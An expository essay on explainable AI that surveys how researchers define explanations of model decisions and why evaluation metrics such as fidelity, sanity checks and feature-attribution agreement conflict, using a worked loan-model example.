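4. To design a transparent model, find a learning procedure *L*_c with *L*_c(*D*) = *c*, where people can comprehend *c* directly, globally or for single cases.

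According to the first definition, the explanations come from the surrogate *c*_g alone. They therefore explain the surrogate, and they apply to the black box only as far as the surrogate imitates it well. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, finds it confusing that researchers call the surrogate itself an explanation, because philosophers of science typically use the word for statements about the causes of something. Mittelstadt prefers to treat a surrogate as a tool for deriving such statements.

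The definition of inspection is much less strict. Almost any picture of the model's behaviour would meet it, even without a comprehensible predictor. A model designed to be transparent has no black box to explain.

The definitions specify a method's inputs and outputs precisely but leave "comprehensible" undefined, and Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had seriously tried to measure it. The definitions also don't cover every explanation of our refused loan. The rule and the weights are explanations of an outcome, and examining the two internal units is a form of inspection. Counterfactuals and past cases fit less well, and Mittelstadt lists both among the methods this classification does not fully capture.

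Guidotti and colleagues contrasted two research communities that would treat our refused loan differently. Machine-learning researchers would examine the units inside the network, while data-mining researchers could stop once they had the rule, since it accounts for the decision.

Guidotti and colleagues concluded that there was "no agreement on what an explanation is". Their evidence was that some papers offered a set of rules, others a decision tree, and others a prototype, meaning a case typical of a group. Part of this evidence is weak, because papers can use different formats without disagreeing about what an explanation is. They point out that a decision tree can be rewritten as a list of if-then rules. Prototypes are better evidence because they give different information from rules. Someone who knows what a typical refused applicant looks like still doesn't know where the boundary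 between refusal and approval lies.

"A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models" gives a working definition of an explanation as an "interface" between people and a decision-maker that is both an accurate proxy for the decision-maker and comprehensible to humans. For a complicated model these two requirements conflict, and the definition doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up to make the explanation comprehensible.

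### Fact, foil and context

Philosophers of science disagreed about explanation long before machine learning. Mittelstadt describes a traditional view on which explanation is a relation between a theory and a fact. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that it is "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context", where the context includes the questioner's interests. On this pragmatic view, an explanation can be good only as an answer to someone's question.

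The context often includes an alternative that the questioner expected. *Explainable AI* (2017) reports that most philosophers and psychologists in the area take why-questions to have the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is called the fact and Q the foil. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that a good answer cites a causal difference between P and Q. Such an answer is often easier to give than a full account because it can leave out every cause they share.

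Changing the foil can completely change a correct explanation. In our table, the foil was an employed car owner over 25, and having no job was the largest penalty. If the applicant instead asks why the model refused her but accepted another 22-year-old who had no job or car and wanted 5,000, the contributions of job, age and car are zero, and the amount accounts for the whole difference of 20 points. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) classes counterfactual explanations as contrastive for a similar reason, since they point to changes in the input that would have produced a different outcome.

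In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew further conclusions about everyday explanations from a survey of more than 250 social science publications on explanation. People select one or two causes from a very large number, and cognitive biases influence their choice. They find statistical generalisations unsatisfying without a cause behind them, so "most applicants like you default" would be a poor answer to our applicant. They also tailor their explanations to what they think the listener already believes. Miller complains that most researchers in explainable AI ignore this work and rely on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation.

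Miller's survey is a good guide to which explanations people will accept, but people can accept false ones. A method that copied how people select explanations might also copy their biases. Mittelstadt cites a critic of the contrastive theory, David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks traditional theories could accommodate those that are. Ruben distinguishes a full explanation, which includes every relevant factor, from the partial ones that people select to suit an audience. Neural networks are unusual because their developers can read every parameter, which provides something like a full explanation, though hardly anyone could use it.

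On the pragmatic view, some explanations can still be better than others. Once our applicant has named the other 22-year-old as her foil, it would be false to tell her that unemployment made the difference, since he has no job either. People who ask the same question about the same foil can judge the answers by the same criterion. The third premise of the complaint against interpretability methods, that different notions of explanation rule out a shared criterion, is therefore too strong.

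### Could researchers do without a definition?

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the search for a definition is a distraction. She agrees that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. But in her view, researchers mistake interpretability for the problem when it is only one possible solution. People usually want it for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and they can often achieve that purpose in other ways.

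Our loan model example supports her view. To find out whether the model uses age, the bank can submit every application twice, once with the age set to 25 and once with it set to 26. The score rises by 20 points each time. The bank has detected the effect of age without having an explanation or defining what counts as one.

This test works because the bank already suspected age. With four inputs it could test them all, but if the model also took a letter from each applicant as input, the bank couldn't test every word, topic and turn of phrase that might influence it. An explanation can then suggest what to test, though the test still provides the proof.

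Some goals, such as acting ethically, are also hard to state well enough to pursue directly. And sometimes the explanation is itself the goal. An American lender, for example, has a duty to give reasons when it refuses an applicant, and it couldn't meet that duty by showing that its approval rates are equal across groups.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a position close to Krishnan's on medical models, arguing that opacity matters only insofar as it undermines efforts to make sure that a model's results generalise or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Explaining the model is one of three strategies. The others are building interpretable models from the start and reliabilism, which roughly means trusting a model because it has proved reliable.

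Krishnan's objection holds wherever a direct test exists, as one often does for known forms of social bias. Definitions are still necessary where a person is owed reasons or where nobody yet knows what to test for. Even in those cases, her argument favours a narrow definition for each purpose over a single definition of "explanation".

### The dispute in mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability might seem to avoid these disagreements, since its researchers all look for mechanisms inside a network. But they don't agree on what "mechanistic" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses:

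- In the narrow technical sense, the word covers research that finds causal mechanisms linking a network's input to its output through its internal representations.
- In the broad technical sense, it covers any description of a model's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it covers whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces.
- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

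Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition, in which an explanation must trace the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate the difference with induction heads, components of a language model that help it continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", an induction head finds the token that followed an earlier "A", which helps the model predict "B". This is a causal mechanism, but under the stricter definition researchers would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier "B" to its prediction.

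The cultural senses of "mechanistic" come from the field's history. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while studying image models, to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps. In 2021 he and his colleagues turned to language models, where an older research community was already studying internal components. The newcomers often came from AI safety and published on forums that the older community didn't read. By 2022 the boundary had become hard to defend. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda counted activation patching, a technique for copying activations from one run of a model into another, as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited for the technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe think that funding and student interest then encouraged the older community to adopt the label.

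Researchers from both traditions now publish together. Saphra, for example, co-wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. But because "mechanistic" can mean that a paper was written by members of a particular community, readers can't tell from the word what sort of explanation the paper contains. Any count of mechanistic papers, such as the 19% that Moshkovitz and colleagues reported, also depends on which meaning is used.

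"Concept" is no better defined. Researchers hope that each unit of a sparse autoencoder will match one concept, but they need a way to decide when a pattern of activations represents anything. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three criteria from earlier work by Harding for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. It must also be possible to make the model misrepresent the property by inserting activations from a case that has it into a case that doesn't.

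The first unit of our loan network meets all three criteria for the property of being employed. Its value is 40 or more for people with jobs and 30 or less for everyone else. Setting it to zero lowers every employed applicant's score by at least 40 points. If the engineer replaces our applicant's value with the 40 from another applicant who is employed, her score rises to 50 and the model grants the loan.

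The same unit also meets the criteria for being over 25. Every combination of job, age and car produces a different total, so a person's age group can be read exactly from the value, and copying in a 20 from someone over 25 gets our applicant her loan. The two findings are compatible because one unit can carry several properties. But a researcher who labelled it "stability" would be choosing a description that the criteria allow but don't require.

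Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such choices depend partly on theory. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, has already assumed that the network represents concepts as directions in its activation space and that only a few are active at a time.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose a definition of a mechanistic explanation. It has four conditions, which a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), summarizes. The explanation must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network and not the software around it. It must be ontic, referring to real entities within the model. It must be causal-mechanistic, tracing a continuous chain of causes step by step. It must also be falsifiable, yielding testable predictions. Of our five explanations of the refused loan, only the internal mechanism qualifies, though they don't regard the other kinds as useless.

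Their standard for such an explanation is explanatory faithfulness. Suppose an explanation predicts intermediate values *s*_i for each layer *i* of a network, and the real activations are *x*_i. The explanation is faithful, over a given set of inputs, to the extent that every *s*_i closely matches *x*_i. An explanation can therefore match the network's final outputs without being faithful. For example, someone could explain our loan model by starting at 50, subtracting the points for the amount, and then adding the points for job, age and car one at a time. This gives the right score for every applicant, but the explanation is not faithful because the network never computes those running totals.

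This definition is much more precise than "no agreement", but it leaves room for dispute over how close a match has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that this depends on the purpose, and that even choosing a measure of precision involves a value judgement. A rough account may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but not for someone who has to guarantee its safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are applying van Fraassen's point about context to neural networks.

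The definition also depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise. If the conjecture is false, some networks will have no explanation that meets the standard and that people can understand. Because the explanations are model-level, they may also miss much of what an AI product does. If the bank's software used a language model to write five assessments and a separate program to pick one, a complete explanation of the language model would not explain the pick.

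Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, cites both papers but still finds that the field has to refine what constitutes an explanation. Trott also asks what it would mean for two models to have the same circuit. Developers number the components within a layer arbitrarily, so "component 1 of layer 3" identifies a component only within one network. Two teams could each produce an explanation that meets all four conditions but have no agreed way to decide whether they had found the same mechanism.

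## How explanations are scored, and why the scores disagree

A bank can score its loan model by comparing the model's predictions with records of who repaid, but no record contains the correct explanation for a prediction. Researchers therefore score explanations with indirect tests, each of which measures one property that a good explanation should have. An explanation that does well on one test may do badly on another.

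### Why there is no answer key

Lipton argues that people ask for explanations when accuracy leaves out something they care about. This also makes explanations hard to score. The usual metrics use only a model's predictions and the true outcomes, so they can't show whether an explanation supplied what was missing. Lipton left open how to prove an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing".

One substitute is to have people mark the right answer in advance, for example by outlining the important parts of each photograph. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* argues that too few datasets have precise annotations of this kind. But more annotations would only partly solve the problem, because they record what a person would look at. If a network recognises wolves by the snow around them, an explanation that highlights the snow is right, even if an annotator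 outlined the wolf.

Guidotti and colleagues thought a common formalism would help by specifying which properties every explanation must have. They suggested soundness, completeness, compactness and comprehensibility as candidates, but found no such formalism in the work they reviewed. Researchers who propose a new method can therefore choose which properties to test.

### Fidelity can be high when the reason is wrong

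Fidelity is the easiest property to compute. For a black box *b*, a surrogate *c* and *n* applicants:

fidelity = (number of applicants for whom *c(x)* = *b(x)*) / *n*

Suppose a bank's model receives each applicant's ethnic group as an input and refuses everyone in group B. An auditor who has postcodes but no data on ethnicity fits a surrogate, which refuses everyone in the north of the city. Here are 100 applicants:

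| | North (surrogate refuses) | South (surrogate grants) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (model grants) | 3 | 57 |
| Group B (model refuses) | 37 | 3 |

The model and the surrogate agree on 57 + 37 = 94 applicants, so fidelity is 0.94. But the surrogate's explanation is wrong. The model would still refuse a member of group B who moved south, and deleting postcodes from the bank's data would change nothing.

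The score is high because group and postcode nearly coincide among these applicants. If the auditor shuffled the postcodes at random and ran both models again, the bank's model would make the same 100 decisions, but the surrogate would match only 52 of them on average. Fidelity therefore depends on the cases used to measure it. In the original data, the six disagreements are the only sign of the mistake, and an auditor satisfied with a score of 0.94 might not examine them.

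Similar failures occur in experiments. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* describes a later test by Guidotti, who found that explanations with high fidelity could still be incorrect. As the number of features grew, rule-based methods missed some of the features that belonged in the rules. Feature-attribution methods missed relevant features and gave others the wrong weights.

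### Deletion tests and retraining tests

The surrogate in the postcode example is not faithful to the model's logic. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) consider faithfulness especially important because a false but convincing explanation can give people unjustified confidence in a model. But people can't read the model's logic to check an explanation against it directly, so researchers test what should follow if the explanation is faithful.

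In a deletion test, the researcher removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. If *x* without its top *k* features is written *x*₋ₖ, the score is

deletion score = | *f(x)* − *f*(*x*₋ₖ) |

A large change in the model's output suggests that the explanation identified features the model depends on. In the loan model from the previous section, the 22-year-old applicant scores 10. Replacing "no job" with "job" changes her score by 40, while replacing "no car" with "car" changes it by 10. An explanation that ranks employment first therefore gets a better deletion score than one that ranks the car first.

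It is less clear how to delete the amount, because the model needs a number there. At 4 points per thousand, replacing 10,000 with 5,000 changes the score by 20, which makes the amount as important as age. Replacing it with 0 changes the score by 40, which makes it as important as employment. Nobody applies for a loan of 0, so the second test uses an application unlike any in the training data. Our simple formula still gives a sensible answer for it, but a neural network might not.

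The problem is worse for images, where researchers usually delete a region by covering or blurring it. If a network becomes less confident that a photograph shows a wolf after a grey square covers the snow, the cause could be the missing snow or the grey square itself. Guidotti and colleagues warn that perturbing and deleting parts of an image can trigger artefacts in a network and make it produce outputs for images it would almost never receive in normal use.

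Retraining is one way to avoid unnatural inputs. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a test called Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018. The researcher trains the model with and without the features that an explanation ranks highest, then compares the two versions. Inputs that lack those features resemble the data the retrained model learned from.

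But retraining changes what the test measures. Suppose the bank's model learned to refuse group B from the past decisions of loan officers who did the same, and its only inputs were ethnic group and postcode. If we shuffle the ethnic groups without retraining, the model's agreement with the officers' decisions falls from 100% to 52% on average. If we remove ethnic group and retrain, the new model will use postcodes instead and still agree with 94% of the decisions. The first result shows how heavily the bank's current model depends on ethnic group, while the second shows how much of the same information remains in the postcodes. If the two groups lived in entirely separate areas, removing ethnic group and retraining would not reduce accuracy, so a correct explanation of the original model would get the worst possible score.

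Krishna and colleagues point out that retraining is also impossible for anyone who can't access the model. Another remedy is to train the model from the start on inputs with random parts hidden, so that it learns to handle deletions. Madsen and colleagues list three new directions for interpretability, one of which is designing models to make faithfulness easy to measure. Designing a model this way may suit a bank that is about to build one, but it doesn't help with a model the bank already has.

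### Completeness and stability

Completeness is a property of feature attributions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define a method as complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline:

Σ_j φ_j = *f(x)* − E[*f(X)*], where *X* comes from the baseline

The baseline can be the training data or a single reference case. If we compare our applicant with an employed car owner over 25 who wants 5,000, the difference is 10 − 100 = −90. The penalties we calculated earlier (40 for employment, 20 for age, 20 for the amount and 10 for the car) also add up to 90, but so would a penalty of 22.5 for each feature. Completeness ensures that the attributions account for the whole difference, but not that they divide it correctly.

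*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* distinguishes two related requirements. The first is identity, which means that identical cases get identical explanations. LIME can fail this test because of its random sampling. The second is stability, which means that similar cases get similar explanations. One common way to measure stability is to find the largest change in the explanation, relative to the change in the input, among all cases *x′* near *x*:

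instability = max over *x′* of ‖*E(x)* − *E(x′)*‖ / ‖*x* − *x′*‖

A method that returned the same scores for everyone would be perfectly stable but useless. A faithful explanation also sometimes has to change sharply because the model does. Our loan model adds 20 points when an applicant is over 25, so a faithful explanation for someone just above that age may differ a lot from one for someone just below it. A stability test would penalize that difference.

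### Comprehensibility and plausibility

Comprehensibility is how well the intended person can understand an explanation in the time available. An experimenter could measure it by giving people an explanation and a time limit, then counting how many of the model's decisions on new applicants they predict correctly. Guidotti and colleagues found that none of the work they reviewed included real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

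Researchers used an explanation's size as a substitute for how hard it is to understand. They counted the non-zero weights in a linear model or the conditions in a rule, or measured the depth of a decision tree. Guidotti and colleagues regarded size as a rough approximation, and it can be rough even for one type of explanation. A list of 20 rules with three conditions each contains 60 conditions, but a person reads it from the top only until a rule applies. If 90% of applicants match the first rule and the rest match only the last, explaining a decision takes an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 60 = 8.7 conditions. Guidotti and colleagues think such an average may be the more accurate measure, although it reflects the work of explaining single cases more than the difficulty of the whole list.

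Size also doesn't depend on what the conditions mean. The rule "no job, aged 25 or under, wants more than 7,500" has three conditions, and so does a rule about the activations of three unnamed units in a neural network.

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person, and researchers can measure it by asking people. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* describes an online survey with 148 responses. Respondents looked at photographs of well-known animals, each with up to six heat maps from three methods, and chose up to two maps they thought were best. They didn't know which method had produced each map. ProtoPNet, a method that compares images with learned prototypes, received 1,045 points, and the other two methods received 763 and 643.

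The survey also asked which parts of each animal should matter for recognising it, and the answers correlated with people's choices. For example, preferences for one method's maps were related to whether respondents expected an elephant's trunk to matter, and ProtoPNet's popularity was related to the stripes on tigers and zebras. People apparently preferred maps that matched their expectations. The ranking is good evidence about plausibility, but respondents could not tell whether the network had used the trunk or the stripes.

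### The 2018 sanity checks

Plausible pictures strongly influenced early work on saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some of these maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image. An edge detector doesn't use a classifier or any training data, so its output can't reveal anything about what a classifier learned. The paper proposed two tests for whether saliency methods had the same defect.

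The first test replaces a network's learned parameters with random ones. The researchers did this one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, until every layer was random. In a second version, they randomised single layers and left the others alone. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. A map that hardly changes can't help debug the network, because any bug must be in the parameters.

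The second test randomises the data. The researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shirt might be labelled "sandal", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method produced the same map for both networks, it could not be explaining the relationship between images and labels.

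Pairs of maps were compared using several measures of similarity. One was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if the order is reversed. Others compared the visual structure of the maps.

The plain gradient, which shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to make a coarser map. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every layer was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, also failed.

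The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. After the researchers randomised several layers, a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map. The rank correlation also remained substantial when they ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs kept it fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Because the method multiplies the gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, shapes in the image can show through even when the gradients are meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that an analyst relying on visual inspection could mistake maps from a network trained on random labels for legitimate explanations.

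Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accepted that a useful method must be sensitive to the model but disputed what the failures showed. Some of the original experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on empty backgrounds, so a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit. The two maps would then look alike even if the saliency method worked perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld suspected the same problem in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that often show one centred object.

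They say the task confounds the comparison because it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses to test the method. They designed tasks in which a trained network would have to rely on different parts of the image than a random one. For one task, they added a shape to some digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. For another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object and produced maps visibly different from those of a random network, but the plain gradient did equally well.

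Yona and Greenfeld had the advantage of knowing roughly what the correct maps should look like. But they studied only two saliency methods and relied heavily on example maps judged by eye, the kind of evidence Adebayo and colleagues had warned about. They also focused on the random-parameter test and did not rerun the random-label test. Their experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but on ordinary photographs its maps may hardly depend on the network. An engineer looking at one map has no easy way to tell which is the case.

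Another 2021 study, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, was closer to the original result. It found that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to random parameters, though it noted that the way of randomising them can matter.

Researchers still use these tests, sometimes to support conclusions the tests can't establish. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the parameters of a new image classifier, found that its maps changed a great deal, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But a method that turned the network's parameters into meaningless noise could also pass, because the noise would change with the parameters. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a method is faithful, although failing it on a suitable task is a reason to reject the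 method.

### The disagreement problem

Practitioners rarely run such tests. They are more likely to apply two methods to the same prediction and find that the results conflict. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem and studied it through interviews, experiments and a user study.

They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who regularly used attribution methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements. The data scientists cared about whether the methods picked the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They didn't mind if the scores themselves differed, because 24 of them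 thought scores from different methods weren't comparable.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the overlap between the top *k* features of explanations *A* and *B*:

feature agreement = |top_k(*A*) ∩ top_k(*B*)| / *k*

The table defines all six. The last column lists their values for LIME and KernelSHAP on a set of photographs. KernelSHAP is a form of SHAP, which gives each feature its average effect on the output over all possible orders of adding the features.

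| Measure | What it measures | LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | Share in both lists at the same position | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in both lists with the same position and sign | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over a chosen set of features | 0.90 |
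| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.93 |

Agreement was usually much lower. The researchers compared six methods on two tables, a collection of news sentences and a collection of photographs. The first table came from COMPAS, a commercial system that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, and had only seven features. Even so, for a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. For a network that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

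On the photographs, agreement between methods depended heavily on the choice of features. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely because both scored large patches of each image. Other methods scored single pixels, and two of them, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image), had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Disagreement also tended to be stronger for a table with 20 features than for the one with seven, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may produce different false explanations.

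Some explanations conflict simply because the methods answer different questions. In every test on the COMPAS table, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed. In our loan formula, the gradient gives employment +40, age +20, the car +10 and each thousand requested −4, so employment comes first. Multiplying these by the applicant's values of 0, 0, 0 and 10 gives 0 for the first three features and −40 for the amount. The two explanations have zero agreement on the top feature, but both are correct. The gradient shows how the score would respond to a change, and the product shows which of her values contributed to the score she got. A practitioner who uses the product to predict the effect of a change may wrongly tell her that getting a job wouldn't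 help.

In the user study, 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, each compared five pairs of explanations for a COMPAS prediction. They said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was available and the product of gradient and input only 7.0% of the time. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their own intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data (23%).

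Choosing the more intuitive explanation rewards plausibility. If a model has learned something unexpected, such as a bias, the faithful explanation may well look wrong.

Krishna and colleagues also report that, of the 14 people who said they encountered disagreements at work, 86% used arbitrary heuristics or didn't know how to resolve them. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two used a metric such as fidelity. With such a small sample, the proportion could easily be different among practitioners in general, but the experiments on real models don't depend on it.

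One response was to make the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) added agreement between explanations to the training objective, which lets a developer control how much they conflict. This may reduce confusion for users, but agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness, since two methods can share a mistake. Training this way also changes the model to suit the explanations.

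### Metrics that contradict each other

Scoring two conflicting explanations may not settle which is better, because the scores can conflict too. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that guided backpropagation and related methods performed very well on other evaluation metrics despite failing the randomisation tests. A developer's choice of metric could therefore put guided backpropagation near the top or the bottom of a ranking.

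Metrics for counterfactual explanations can conflict by design. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) lists several in use. A counterfactual should be close to the original case, change few features, avoid changes that the person can't make, and resemble real cases. It should also lie in a region where most cases get the desired outcome. Our loan applicant could get approved by asking for 5,000 or by getting a job. If we measure closeness by the change in score, asking for 5,000 is better, because it brings her exactly to the minimum for approval. But getting a job puts her more safely among the applicants whom the model accepts.

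The paper observes that many methods optimise particular measures, and that studies introducing a new method generally show it beating older ones on selected metrics. Such a result may mean only that the researchers tested the method on the measures they had designed it to optimise. The paper describes choosing a counterfactual by generating candidates with several methods, discarding any that another candidate beats overall, and picking the remaining one closest to an imaginary ideal with the best value on every measure. This is reasonable, but someone still has to choose the measures and put them on a common scale.

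Tests on language models have raised similar doubts. Many of these models use attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to positions in a text, and some researchers treated large weights as a sign of important words. Madsen and colleagues explain that the older models they discuss mix information from several words before applying attention, so a large weight on one position doesn't necessarily mean that the word there was important. They also cite studies in which the faithfulness of importance scores varied with both the task and the model, so a developer can't look up the most faithful method in a general ranking.

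Sometimes no method can satisfy all the criteria. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that completeness conflicts with one kind of stability. Suppose we want a linear model's attributions to depend only on its weights, so that every applicant gets the same scores. If two applicants request different amounts and so have different outputs, complete attributions must add up to a different total for each, so their scores can't be the same.

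*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and it includes a computer-checked proof. "Complete" seems to have a different meaning here, that the ranking puts every feature above or below every other. The result requires only that models of about the same quality can rely on different features. For example, a bank might train its model twice on data with both monthly and yearly income, and one version might rely on the monthly figure and the other on the yearly one. A faithful ranking would change between the two versions, so it wouldn't be stable, while a ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about one of them. The bank can avoid both problems by calling the two features equally important, but then the ranking isn't complete.

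### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general result, published in *PNAS* in 2024, about attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which their supporters often present as reasons to trust the methods.

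The theorem concerns questions about how a model behaves near a particular case. For example, would a small increase in an applicant's savings raise or lower her score? A user sees the attribution and must answer "raise" or "lower". Let *p* be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models for which the truth is "raise", and *q* the lowest among all models for which it is "lower". The theorem states that

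*p* + *q* ≤ 1

Someone who tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the case in question, and some of the baseline must lie outside the small neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with different straight-line segments outside it. Moderately sized neural networks satisfy the second assumption.

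A small example shows how the proof works. Let *z* be savings in units of £10,000. Our applicant has *z* = 1, and the baseline is someone with no savings. The first model's score is *z*. The second model's score is 2*z* up to *z* = 0.75, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls by 2 for each further unit. Both models give the baseline 0 and our applicant 1. Since savings are the only feature, a complete method must attribute the whole difference to them, so the attribution is 1 in both cases. But saving a little more would raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second. If a user who sees an attribution of 1 answers "raise" with probability *r*, the user is right about the first model with probability *r* and about the second with probability 1 − *r*, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

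When there are many features, the proof uses models that depend on only one of them. Linearity guarantees that this feature's score is the same as it would be on its own, and completeness then determines the score. Bilodeau and colleagues can pair any behaviour near the applicant with any attribution by altering the model far from the applicant.

One study of cancer trials used Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates, to assess eligibility rules for patients. The researchers interpreted values close to zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on survival results. The theorem shows that a zero attribution doesn't justify this conclusion by itself, because a feature can score zero even when the model is sensitive to it.

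A worst-case theorem might matter little in practice if the troublesome models never occurred, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested how well explanation methods could predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the true answers, they varied the feature by up to 10% of its range and ran the network on the altered cases. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

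The image results may be less worrying than they sound, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, and few people want to know what would happen if one pixel changed. Larger patches, such as those on which LIME and KernelSHAP agreed in the experiments by Krishna and colleagues, might have given different results. The results for tables are more relevant to a bank, because an applicant would ask about a column such as income.

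### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem leaves several ways to learn about a model. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour. If the question concerns a small enough change to the input, the plain gradient gives the right answer because it measures the slope at that input. SHAP and integrated gradients can still divide the difference in score between an applicant and a baseline, which is what completeness was designed for. A user who knows more about the model than the theorem assumes, for example that more savings can never lower a score, may be able to draw conclusions that the attribution alone doesn't support.

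The most general alternative is to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, and knows that the output never changes faster than a rate *L*. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if she tests *n* random values, she will never report an effect where there is none, and she will detect a real one with a probability of at least

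1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five tests are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that similar reliability would take about 20,000 runs. That is feasible for many models, but the user has to know which ten pixels to test.

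## Whether explanations reveal biases and bugs

An explanation can score well for fidelity, completeness or stability and still not help an engineer find a bug. Researchers can test directly whether it helps by planting a defect, such as a bias or a bug, and counting how often people find it.

Detecting biases and bugs can mean three tasks. Confirmation is checking for a defect that someone already suspects, such as a loan model's dependence on age. Discovery is finding a defect that nobody suspected. Selection is picking the least biased of several models. A method may be good at confirmation and useless for discovery, so the claim that explanations "reveal bias" means little until someone specifies the task.

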